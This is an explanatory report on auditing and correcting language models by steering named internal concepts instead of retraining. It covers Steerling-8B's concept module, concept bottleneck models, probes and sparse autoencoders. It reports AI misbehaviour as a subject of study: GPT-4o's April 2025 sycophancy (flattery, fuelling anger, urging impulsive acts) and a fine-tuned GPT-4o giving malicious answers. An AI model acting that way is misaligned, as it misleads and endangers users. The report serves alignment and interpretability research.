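# Auditing and correcting trained AI models through their internal concepts instead of retraining

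## How trained models are corrected, and what a concept control would change

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts a very large collection of writing well. When a finished model misbehaves, for example by flattering its users or explaining how to build a bomb, developers usually collect examples of better behaviour and train it further, because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite.

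An alternative is to adjust the model's internal computation while it runs. Parts of that computation correspond to ideas that people recognise, such as sarcasm or state elections, and researchers can strengthen or weaken some of these parts without further training. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) makes the boldest claim for this approach. It comes from Guide Labs, the company that makes Steerling-8B, a language model with such concepts built in. The paper proposes to replace the whole cycle of collecting examples and retraining with finding the concept responsible for a fault and suppressing it. How much time that would save depends on how long each step of the ordinary cycle takes.

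### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list using information from other positions in the text. The list at a given position is called the hidden state at that position. To update the lists, the layers use a fixed set of numbers called weights. The weights stay the same for every user, but the model computes new hidden states for each text. Any form of retraining changes the weights, while a concept control leaves them alone and changes the hidden states or the scores computed from them.

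Those scores come at the very end, where the model compares the last hidden state with a stored row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. In the notation of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical paper on Steerling-8B, the score of a candidate token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $W_y$ is the row for that token. This score is the token's logit. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities, and what counts in it is the gap between them: raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Suppose that after "Your business plan is" the token "brilliant" has a logit 2 higher than "risky". It is then about seven times as likely. Any change to the hidden state that closes the gap makes the flattery no likelier than the warning.

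Training on raw text alone produces a base model. A base model may answer a question, but it may also continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's version of this stage. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on answers that people or earlier models wrote. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. Fine-tuning also refers more generally to training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which is how most retraining happens.

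Prompting is an easier alternative to retraining. A developer puts instructions in a system prompt before the user's words, and those tokens influence the hidden states after them as any other text would.

### The correction loop and its slow stages

Correcting a released model by retraining takes six stages. Someone notices the fault, and someone works out what causes it. A team then collects examples of the behaviour it wants, trains the model on them and tests the result. If the team finds the old fault or a new one, the process starts over. Otherwise, the company releases the retrained model.

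People who call this slow tend to be thinking of the training stage, for which there are good public figures. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports wall-clock times for a fully open family of models. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 H100 chips, at a cost the paper puts at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went on the base model, which a correction would normally leave alone, and about nine on post-training. For supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights) side by side for 36 hours. They then spent about 12 hours, a quarter of that stage, evaluating, merging and confirming the results. All these times are for building a new model, not correcting an existing one.

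Fine-tuning can sometimes correct a fault in minutes or hours rather than weeks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each the malicious answers had all but disappeared. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well. But Wang and colleagues warn that the result holds for this type of fault and not for misbehaviour in general. Their case was also easy, because they had introduced the fault themselves, knew what it was, and had a set of questions that brought it out and an automatic grader that recognised it.

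Without those advantages the diagnosis can take months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff first measured the habit in November 2025, shortly after GPT-5.1 came out, and found ChatGPT using the word "goblin" nearly three times as often as before. They found the cause only after GPT-5.4. A reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had been scoring creature metaphors higher, and the habit had spread to answers that did not use that personality. By then GPT-5.5 was in training, so the company tried to curb the habit with an instruction in the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. Some of the delay was a choice, since the goblins did not look alarming at first, but faster training would not have shortened it.

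The cost of collecting examples is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write theirs, which costs little, but correcting a fault in medical advice, for example, may require doctors to write or check the answers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented correction of a model in public use shows all of this, and also that laboratories do not rely on retraining alone. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, markedly more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

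The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. This removed the faulty version about five days after it first appeared, without any retraining.

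Both stopgaps had limits. Willison (2025), a programmer, compared the system prompts from before and after the change and found that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the trouble, so the new prompt only counteracted a fault that remained in the weights. The rollback removed the fault, but it also removed everything else in the update, including work on memory and fresher data, and it depended on having a good earlier version.

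The lasting fix came with a new model a little over three months later. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in post-training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the drop. OpenAI also states that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited impact than post-training. It gives no figures for this, though its choice of post-training as the remedy suggests that it believed the claim.

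OpenAI released the update without recognizing its sycophancy as a problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. Its fuller account says, more tentatively, that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

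### What counts as a concept

Someone could have turned the sycophancy down directly only if the model had a concept of sycophancy to adjust. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. The variable, such as a direction in the model's hidden states, helps produce the output, and an engineer can alter it. The description in their case consists of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and a few characteristic words. A person chooses a concept control by its description, but the control acts on the variable, so it does what the person expects only if the two match.

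Sometimes it is easy to check whether a variable matches its concept. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; revised 2026), an essay by the head of Guide Labs, lists British English spelling among the concepts that Steerling-8B learned without anyone specifying them. Anyone can check whether the texts where that variable is high contain "colour" or "color". Turning the variable up should change the spelling and very little else.

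Sycophancy is a much more doubtful case. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built a control for it in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As is usual, the direction to push along was the difference between the model's average hidden states when it agrees with the user and when it disagrees. Buchan then tested both sides of every topic. On matters of taste, the model had been agreeing both with users who preferred cats to dogs and with users who preferred the reverse. The control cut agreement on such topics by 92% on one side and 75% on the other. But it also cut agreement with plainly true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%, which a test limited to matters of taste would have missed. The control therefore acted on something closer to agreement in general than to sycophancy.

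A better-chosen variable can give better control. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) sorted their examples by whether the user's claim was true, and studied agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise of the user separately. In several models these behaviours lay along different directions, and pushing along one direction strongly changed that behaviour while leaving the others nearly unchanged. In the main model, the two kinds of agreement were almost indistinguishable in the early layers and became distinct only in later ones. This probably helps explain Buchan's result, since that control acted at an early layer and came from examples that did not separate true claims from false ones.

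"Sycophancy" covers several variables, so a control that stops a model endorsing false claims may leave its flattery untouched. The GPT-4o update also fuelled anger and encouraged rash decisions, so it may have involved even more variables. A subtler problem, usually called leakage, occurs when a variable's label is accurate but the variable also carries other information. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. An engineer who turned down "sports" would unintentionally change how the model treats men and women.

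### Which stages a concept control would shorten

The commonest concept control is steering, which adds a multiple of the concept's direction $w$ to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. An edit to the last hidden state changes each token's logit by exactly $\alpha\, w^\top W_y$, so one can calculate its effect in advance. Later layers transform an edit made at an earlier layer, so one has to run the model to learn its effect.

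With a concept control, someone chooses a strength instead of training the model. This is quick but not trivial. Buchan tried seven settings, and at the highest, fewer than 68% of the model's replies were usable answers. There is also less work in collecting examples, though how much less depends on the model. If the model comes with named concepts, there may be nothing to collect, but in an ordinary model someone still has to gather examples to find the concept's direction. Release is easier too, because the weights don't change and an operator can switch off the control as easily as removing a line from a system prompt.

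A concept control would change what developers need to diagnose. To retrain well, OpenAI needed to know which reward signals had produced the sycophancy. With a concept control, it would only need to find the variable inside the model that carries the sycophancy, which may be much easier. The drawback is that this doesn't remove the cause in training, so the next model will inherit the fault, as GPT-5.5 inherited the goblins.

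A concept control would change little about how people notice faults, though it might warn them earlier. Wang and colleagues found an internal variable, called the "toxic persona", that controls the malicious behaviour in their experiments. It became markedly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, at a point where their ordinary test for malicious answers still read zero. But they had picked this variable out of 2.1 million by starting from a fault they already knew about, and it is harder to watch for a fault that nobody has thought of.

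A concept control would need as much testing as retraining does. It may need more, because retraining can include examples of what should stay the same, while pushing a model along a direction includes no such check. Buchan's unwanted effect was found only because the test included true statements. The GPT-4o fault reached the public because the company had no test for sycophancy before the release, so it would also have had no measure for judging a sycophancy control.

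OpenAI stopped the harm in days with a prompt and a rollback, but the durable repair took three months. A concept control would likely be most valuable between the quick fix and the durable repair, if it were as fast as a prompt and its effect were closer in depth to that of post-training.

### The argument for replacement

Guide Labs wants its concept controls to be more than a better temporary fix. Adebayo, who cites the GPT-4o rollback as one of the failures that motivate the company's work, writes of replacing "slow, opaque correction loops" with controls on concepts. The company reports that its controls cut Steerling-8B's harmful answers from 80% to 29% on a set of test prompts. It also says that the method depends on the quality of the concepts and that it has only begun to stress-test the method's reliability. The argument that such controls can replace retraining needs six premises.

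1. The model computes with variables that people can name. Where one name covers several variables, or a variable matches no human idea, an engineer cannot tell what the control will do.
2. An audit can find which of these variables caused a given fault. It is not enough that a variable was active during a bad answer; changing it has to change the answer.
3. Changing those variables corrects the fault with few side effects, that is, few changes other than the intended one.
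4. The result is at least as good as retraining gives, on the same faults and with comparable effort on both sides.
5. The concepts cover the faults that matter, including faults that nobody listed when choosing the concepts.
6. The correction holds on inputs that nobody tested, including inputs from people who are trying to defeat it.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, concept controls would be a useful addition to prompts and rollbacks. They could replace prompts and rollbacks only if the other three premises also hold.

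## Models built with named concepts inside

The most direct way to satisfy the first premise is to choose the concepts before training and build the model so that its predictions pass through them. Nobody then has to search the finished model for a sarcasm variable, because it already has a variable with that name that was trained to represent sarcasm. However, someone has to label the training data with concepts, no list of concepts is complete enough to generate text from, and the constraint may make the model perform worse.

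### From classifiers to text generators

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, one layer holds a number for each item on a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, and the answer is a weighted sum of those numbers. The numbers in an ordinary image classifier's layers have no such labels. A concept bottleneck model for birds might estimate wing colour and beak length, then predict the species from those estimates alone. If the beak estimate is wrong, a person can correct it and the answer changes accordingly. Training requires labels for both the answers and the concepts, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the concept labels can be expensive.

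CB-LLM automates concept labelling. For a task such as telling good restaurant reviews from bad ones, ChatGPT lists relevant concepts for each category. A second program then scores how closely each review matches each concept in meaning. Finally, a correction step sets a review's score to zero for any concept listed under a category other than the review's true one. With this step, accuracy on four standard datasets came within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and slightly exceeded it on two. Without it, accuracy was about 1 to 5 points lower. Because the step uses the right answer to adjust the concept scores, some of the recovered accuracy may come from concept variables that have learned the category rather than the concept they are named after.

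Sun and colleagues also tested concept control by deleting the concept "overpriced" from a model trained on Yelp reviews. The model's verdict on 2,726 test reviews switched from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of these reviews did complain about the price. The deletion therefore mostly had the effect that the concept's name suggests, but about a fifth of the changed verdicts are not explained by price complaints.

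Generating text is harder, because a model can't write a paragraph about sport from the concept "sport" alone. It also needs grammar, names and some record of the previous sentence. Sun and colleagues therefore placed an unlabelled layer beside the concept layer and fed both into the output. But the output could then depend entirely on the unlabelled layer, leaving the concepts with no effect on the text. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to recover the concept from the unlabelled layer, and at the same time trained that layer to make the classifier fail.

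When Sun and colleagues turned up the concept for one kind of news, the generated text matched it 85% of the time with this contest in training and 52% without it. On a dataset with fourteen categories, the figures were 76% and 21%. But perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text (lower is better), was higher than for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three of the four datasets. On Yelp reviews it roughly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.0. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because broken text scores around 500. A more serious limitation is that these text generators had only two to fourteen concepts, taken straight from the datasets' categories.

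*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a model with many more concepts, 718 in total. The model, CB-pLM, treats a protein as a text whose letters are amino acids and learns to fill in masked letters. Databases supply some of the concept labels, such as the organism a protein comes from, and software calculates others, such as its electric charge. The team trained versions with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. Like CB-LLM, the model has a known part and an unlabelled part, and training penalises overlap between them.

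The researchers tested control by masking 5% of a protein's sequence, setting one of fourteen calculable properties higher or lower, and letting the model fill the gaps. The property moved in the intended direction 97% to 98% of the time, compared with 69% to 82% for comparable models that received the concepts as tags in their input. The design also made it possible to find one kind of fault by inspecting the weights, without running the model. When the researchers deliberately spoiled the training of one concept, aromaticity, its output weights were close to zero, so turning it up could have no effect.

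The effect on model quality is less clear. At 24 million parameters, CB-pLM had much lower perplexity than an ordinary protein model (4.29 against 8.20), but at 150 million it did slightly worse (3.20 against 2.97), and increasing its size from 650 million to 3 billion brought no improvement. Ismail and colleagues consider the unlabelled part unavoidable because leaving it out would reduce performance too much, and they concede that it can still contain some information about the concepts.

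### Labelling a trillion tokens

Ordinary text isn't labeled with the concepts it contains, so Guide Labs, where Ismail is now chief science officer, built a system called Atlas to supply the labels for Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, Atlas splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of around 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. An open model from the French company Mistral then gives each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for its subject, purpose and tone. For example, a passage about a cartoon fishing trip received the tags "lure-use" and "lighthearted". This stage produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

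In the second stage, a clustering program sorts the tags by meaning into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" end up together. Atlas discards about 17,000 incoherent groups, and the Mistral model writes a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others. Further passes merge near-duplicates, which leaves about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732.

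In the third stage, a much smaller model learns from 2.3 million of the chunks to predict these labels, then applies them to the whole training collection of 11 billion chunks (1.5 trillion tokens).

Most of the concepts on this list are topics. Science accounts for 38% of them, and technology and the social sciences for 15% each, because the concepts follow the subjects of the training text. The list is helpful when a model brings up a topic where it doesn't belong. It is less helpful for flattery or recklessness, because few of the labels describe conduct.

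The labels also become less accurate at each stage. A language model rated how relevant they were to their chunks on a scale of 1 to 5. The raw tags averaged 3.62 and the merged concepts 3.50. The final annotator, which produced the labels Steerling-8B trained on, averaged 2.94 on text it had not seen. Guide Labs counts a score of 2 or higher as a success, meaning the concept is at least minimally present.

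A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group, so Guide Labs also tested the concepts on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in the text belonging to each of 100 concepts, and tried to name what the words in each list had in common. They recognised an idea in 55% of their responses and reported noise in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated several candidate names without knowing where they came from. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50, while the names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less. This is decent evidence that the descriptions suit the text, but not yet that any variable in the model matches its description, because Atlas writes the descriptions before the model exists.

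### Rebuilding the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts from a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in one by one, beginning wherever it is most confident. Guide Labs chose this design partly because concepts tend to span whole phrases, and partly because a model trained on masked text can meaningfully represent a missing word. The concept module comes after the last layer and takes in the hidden state $h$ at each position, just before the model computes its output scores.

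In the module, a small network estimates the probability that each known concept is present at that position. Every concept has its own direction, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The module multiplies each direction by the concept's probability and adds up the results to get the known part, $\hat{k}$. A second network does the same for about 100,000 discovered concepts, three times as many, to get the discovered part, $\hat{u}$. These have no labels (the paper calls them "unknown"), so people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Whatever the two sums fail to reproduce is the residual, $\varepsilon$:

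$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The model computes its logits from the rebuilt state $\bar{h}$. Multiplying a sum by a token's row of output weights gives the same result as multiplying each part separately and then adding, so every logit splits without any approximation:

$$\ell_y = W_y^\top \hat{k} + W_y^\top \hat{u} + W_y^\top \varepsilon$$

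The first two terms split into one contribution per concept. In its final form, the module keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each position, so each logit splits into at most 160 concept contributions plus the residual.

The three parts always add up to the original $h$ when nobody intervenes, because the residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over. Any model's hidden state could be split just as exactly along arbitrary directions, so the exactness is not much of an achievement. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that with a large residual the split would be correct but practically uninformative. The split also covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that a sarcasm concept raised a word's score, but not why the earlier layers made that concept active.

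*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the module that had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two versions in smaller models and kept the residual because the version without it lost too much capability. To limit how much the model depends on the residual, Guide Labs randomly blanks out part of it during training, 10% at first and 30% later. The residual still accounted for about an eighth of the total logit magnitude late in training.

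### What the training losses do

A loss is a number that measures error, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Steerling-8B's training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. One is the usual loss for predicting text, computed from the rebuilt state. The other three are meant to make the parts of that state meaningful.

The concept loss ties the known concepts to Atlas's labels. Since a label belongs to a whole chunk and not to any particular word, the module first combines its estimates for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

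$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

For three tokens with estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Training pushes this value towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. In a labelled chunk, one token with a high estimate is enough to make the loss small, even if the concept is actually expressed in other words. The loss also treats a concept as absent whenever its label is missing, although Atlas may have missed it.

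The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the part that the correct labels would produce. If they matched it perfectly, the residual would contain almost nothing. Without this loss, the model could rely on the residual for most of its predictions and leave the concepts unused.

The independence loss penalises correlation between the known part and the discovered part. Without it, if a discovered concept nearly duplicated "sports", the model would keep producing text about football even after an engineer turned down the known concept. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to address the same problem. Both their classifier and Guide Labs's penalty are linear, so either could miss a concept that is encoded nonlinearly. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear penalty is right here because the output scores are themselves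 linear in the parts.

At the start of training, the model's estimates of the known concepts are little better than guesses. If the model had to predict text from these estimates, the text-prediction loss would reshape them to carry whatever information helped, regardless of their labels, which is how leakage begins. Guide Labs therefore replaces the estimates with the labelled concepts every time at first, half the time by the end of the main training run, and not at all by the end of a shorter second run. Koh and colleagues used the correct concepts throughout training, but Steerling-8B has to work without them because nobody has labelled the text it will generate.

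Shifting the model from the labels to its own estimates caused a problem in the last third of the main run, when the known and discovered parts began to overlap. By then the model was also working from text with most of the words masked. Guide Labs had not seen this overlap in its small trials. In the second run, it masked fewer words and penalized overlap between the known concepts and the residual, and the measured overlap fell by 19%. That run also included short phases that trained the model to respond when someone adjusts a concept.

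### Turning a concept down

A small example makes it easier to see what suppression does to the scores. Suppose that the hidden state consists of only two numbers. The known part is $(0.8, 0)$, the discovered part $(0, 0.5)$ and the residual $(0.1, -0.1)$. Token $y$ has output weights $(2, 1)$ and token $z$ has $(-1, 2)$. Multiplying and adding gives these contributions:

| Token | Known | Discovered | Residual | Logit |
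|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| $z$ | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

$y$ leads $z$ by 2.3, which makes it about ten times as likely. Most of $y$'s score comes from one known concept, whose direction is $(1, 0)$, and an engineer wants less of that concept.

The obvious method is to subtract the direction $(1, 0)$ from the hidden state. At strength 1, this lowers the logit of $y$ by 2, to 0.2. But the first weight of $z$ is negative, so the same subtraction raises its logit by 1, to 0.9. This unintentionally makes $z$ about twice as likely as $y$, even though $z$ may be unrelated to the concept. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, many have negative weights along any direction, and the logits of those with the most negative weights rise the most. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, it boosted words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

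Steerling-8B subtracts on one side only. For each token $v$ the model calculates how far the concept's direction $e_c$, scaled to length 1, raises that token's score, and subtracts this amount only if it is positive:

$$\ell_v \rightarrow \ell_v - s \cdot \text{ReLU}(W_v^\top e_c)$$

Here $s$ is the strength, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For $y$ the product is 2, so its logit falls to 0.2 as before. For $z$ the product is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so its logit stays at −0.1. Token $y$ remains slightly ahead, but a strength above 1.15 would put it behind $z$. The probability of $z$ still rises somewhat, because probabilities have to sum to one and $y$ has lost some of its share. But $z$ gains no advantage over the tokens unrelated to the concept, whereas plain subtraction would have multiplied its odds against each of them by about 2.7.

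The one-sided rule has two drawbacks. First, it is less accurate than removing exactly what the concept contributed to each logit, though it produces fewer stray words. The concept had been lowering $z$ by 0.8, and exact removal would put $z$ at 0.7 and $y$ at 0.6, so part of the rise in $z$ is a true consequence of the concept's absence. Second, the rule applies whether or not the concept is active. Suppressing "publishing" would presumably make "journal" less likely even in a sentence about someone's diary.

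Suppression in Steerling-8B also pushes the hidden states away from the concept in the later layers, before the concept module. The formula for this push has no gate, so the push could bring back some of the unwanted lift when the same output weights later multiply the altered hidden state.

### The price of the constraint

CB-LLM starts from a trained model, while Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B from scratch because it holds that models learn concepts best while still forming their representations. The main training run took about 21 days on 320 A100 chips. A developer who already has a good model can't get Steerling's concepts by adding a component to it.

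To test whether the concepts also make a model worse, Guide Labs trained small next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, using amounts of compute that spanned three orders of magnitude. For each of these four families, the company fitted a curve to the lowest prediction loss reached with a given amount of compute $C$. For the next-token models, the loss fell as $C^{-0.060}$ without concepts and $C^{-0.070}$ with them. For the diffusion models, it fell as $C^{-0.053}$ without concepts and $C^{-0.072}$ with them. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concepts impose a small offset that stays fixed as scale increases. Ismail and colleagues had called it a "fixed tax" in their 2025 post, after finding that models of three sizes learned at almost the same rate with and without the earlier module.

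Madsen and colleagues don't believe that models with concepts improve faster and will eventually overtake the others, although the exponents, read literally, imply this. The list of concepts is the same size for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. It therefore hurts the smallest models most, and as models grow, the shrinking penalty looks like rapid improvement on a graph. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty does not increase over the range tested, but weaker evidence of its size at 8 billion parameters, where the company relied on extrapolation. The better of its two extrapolations predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

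The table compares the full-size model with other developers' models, each trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. It gives the base models' percentage scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), then the averages over all the tests that Madsen and colleagues report.

| Model | Knowledge, base | Mathematics, base | Average of 7 tests, base | Average of 6 tests, instruction-tuned |
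|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs describes the base Steerling-8B model as within about 10% of its peers on average, which is roughly right, as the six others average 57.8. It is level with LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but some 8 to 16 points behind the other four. The instruction-tuned version, the kind of model most people use, scores about a quarter below the average of its peers. None of the peers is newer than early 2025.

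It is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to the concepts. The other models had more compute, and Steerling-8B's main training data contained little mathematics and code. An overly aggressive masking schedule also damaged its general knowledge, though the second run recovered 17 points on the knowledge test. The diffusion design is probably not the main reason, since LLaDA is also a diffusion model and does much better. The cleanest test would be to compare Steerling-8B with a model trained on the same data and schedule but without the concept module.

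Smaller systems allow that kind of comparison. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small concept-producing networks to several layers of an existing model and base the final prediction only on those concepts. The concepts start unlabeled, and language models name them after training. In a task with 28 overlapping emotions, an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.523 on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every emotion equal weight. The version with concepts scored 0.459, with most of the drop on rare emotions. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the task, then froze it and trained only the concept networks and the final predictor, the score rose to 0.509.

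One of the control models suggests why performance drops. It had the same narrow path to the output but no training pressure to keep the concepts distinct, and it scored 0.451, no better than the version with that pressure. The narrow path therefore seems to cause the drop, rather than the pressure to keep concepts distinct. Results on other tasks fit this explanation. When the task was to sort news into four topics, the drop was less than half a percentage point. When the task was to guess a missing verb from the model's entire vocabulary, the right word was among its top ten guesses 81% of the time with concepts and 87% without. Writing text is much more like guessing the verb than sorting news.

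In return, Ranjbar and colleagues could adjust a finished model without retraining all of it. They froze a toxic-comment detector and trained only a set of multipliers on its concepts and a small correction to its scores, to make it less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. Swapping the group named in a comment shifted the toxicity logit by 0.45 on average before the adjustment and by 0.24 after it. The detector's F1 score fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the detector became somewhat worse at ranking toxic comments that mention a group above harmless ones that don't.

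Their design has no residual, so the prediction can't use anything the concepts fail to capture, which lowers accuracy. Steerling-8B passes this remainder on to the output. That probably avoids much of the accuracy loss, but it also means that part of the model's computation affects the output without going through any concept that someone could turn down.

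## Finding concepts in a model that is already trained

Most deployed models have no concept layer like Steerling-8B's and were not trained to keep their concepts separate. To weaken a concept in one of these models, you first have to find it. One approach is to start with a chosen concept and use labelled examples to find its direction in the hidden states. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder, which produces thousands or millions of directions without being given any concepts, and then work out what those directions represent.

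### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest method is to run the model on texts that express the concept and texts that don't, record the hidden states at one layer, and subtract one group's average from the other's:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built such directions from 72 pairs of answers per concept. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one expresses the concept. As a control, they randomly shuffled the answers between the two groups and recomputed the direction. If the shuffled direction changes the model's behaviour as much as the real one, the effect comes from steering itself rather than from the concept.

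Pairing matters because a concept may be only a small part of the hidden state. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a test that gave a model 948 social situations under three sycophantic personas and a neutral one. Hidden states for the same situation under two personas had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the neutral persona's hidden state for each situation cancelled out the situation's effect and left the shift due to the persona. But any other difference between the two groups stays in the direction, as probably happened with Buchan's sycophancy control.

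A linear probe also uses labelled examples. It is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a concept is present from the hidden state:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for texts with the concept and low for texts without it. Since $w$ has as many numbers as the hidden state, it can also serve as a direction.

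The two methods can give different directions for the same data. Suppose that each hidden state consists of two numbers, that two flattering texts give $(3, 1)$ and $(5, 3)$, and that two plain texts give $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$. The averages are $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, so the difference is $(2, 0)$. This direction uses only the first number, which doesn't separate the groups because 3 occurs in both. The first number minus the second is 2 for both flattering texts and 0 for both plain ones, so a probe will find a direction near $(1, -1)$. That direction detects flattery better but may be worse for controlling it, because pushing along it also changes the second number, which has the same average in both groups and may have nothing to do with flattery. Detecting flattery perfectly also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

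Either direction becomes a control in the same ways. Adding a multiple of it is ordinary steering. One can also remove the concept, or fix it at a chosen value $c$. With $\hat{w}$ as the direction scaled to length 1, the formulas are

$$h'_{\text{remove}} = h - (\hat{w}^\top h)\,\hat{w}, \qquad h'_{\text{fix}} = h + (c - \hat{w}^\top h)\,\hat{w}$$

Removing the direction $(1, 0)$ from the flattering state $(5, 3)$ gives $(0, 3)$, which overshoots because plain texts average 2 in the first number. Fixing that number at 2 gives $(2, 3)$, but then every text has the same amount of the concept, including texts where more would be appropriate.

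### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a finished model's hidden states. It rests on the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes how active each feature $i$ is:

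$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}(e_i^\top h + b_i)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activation:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a sparsity penalty:

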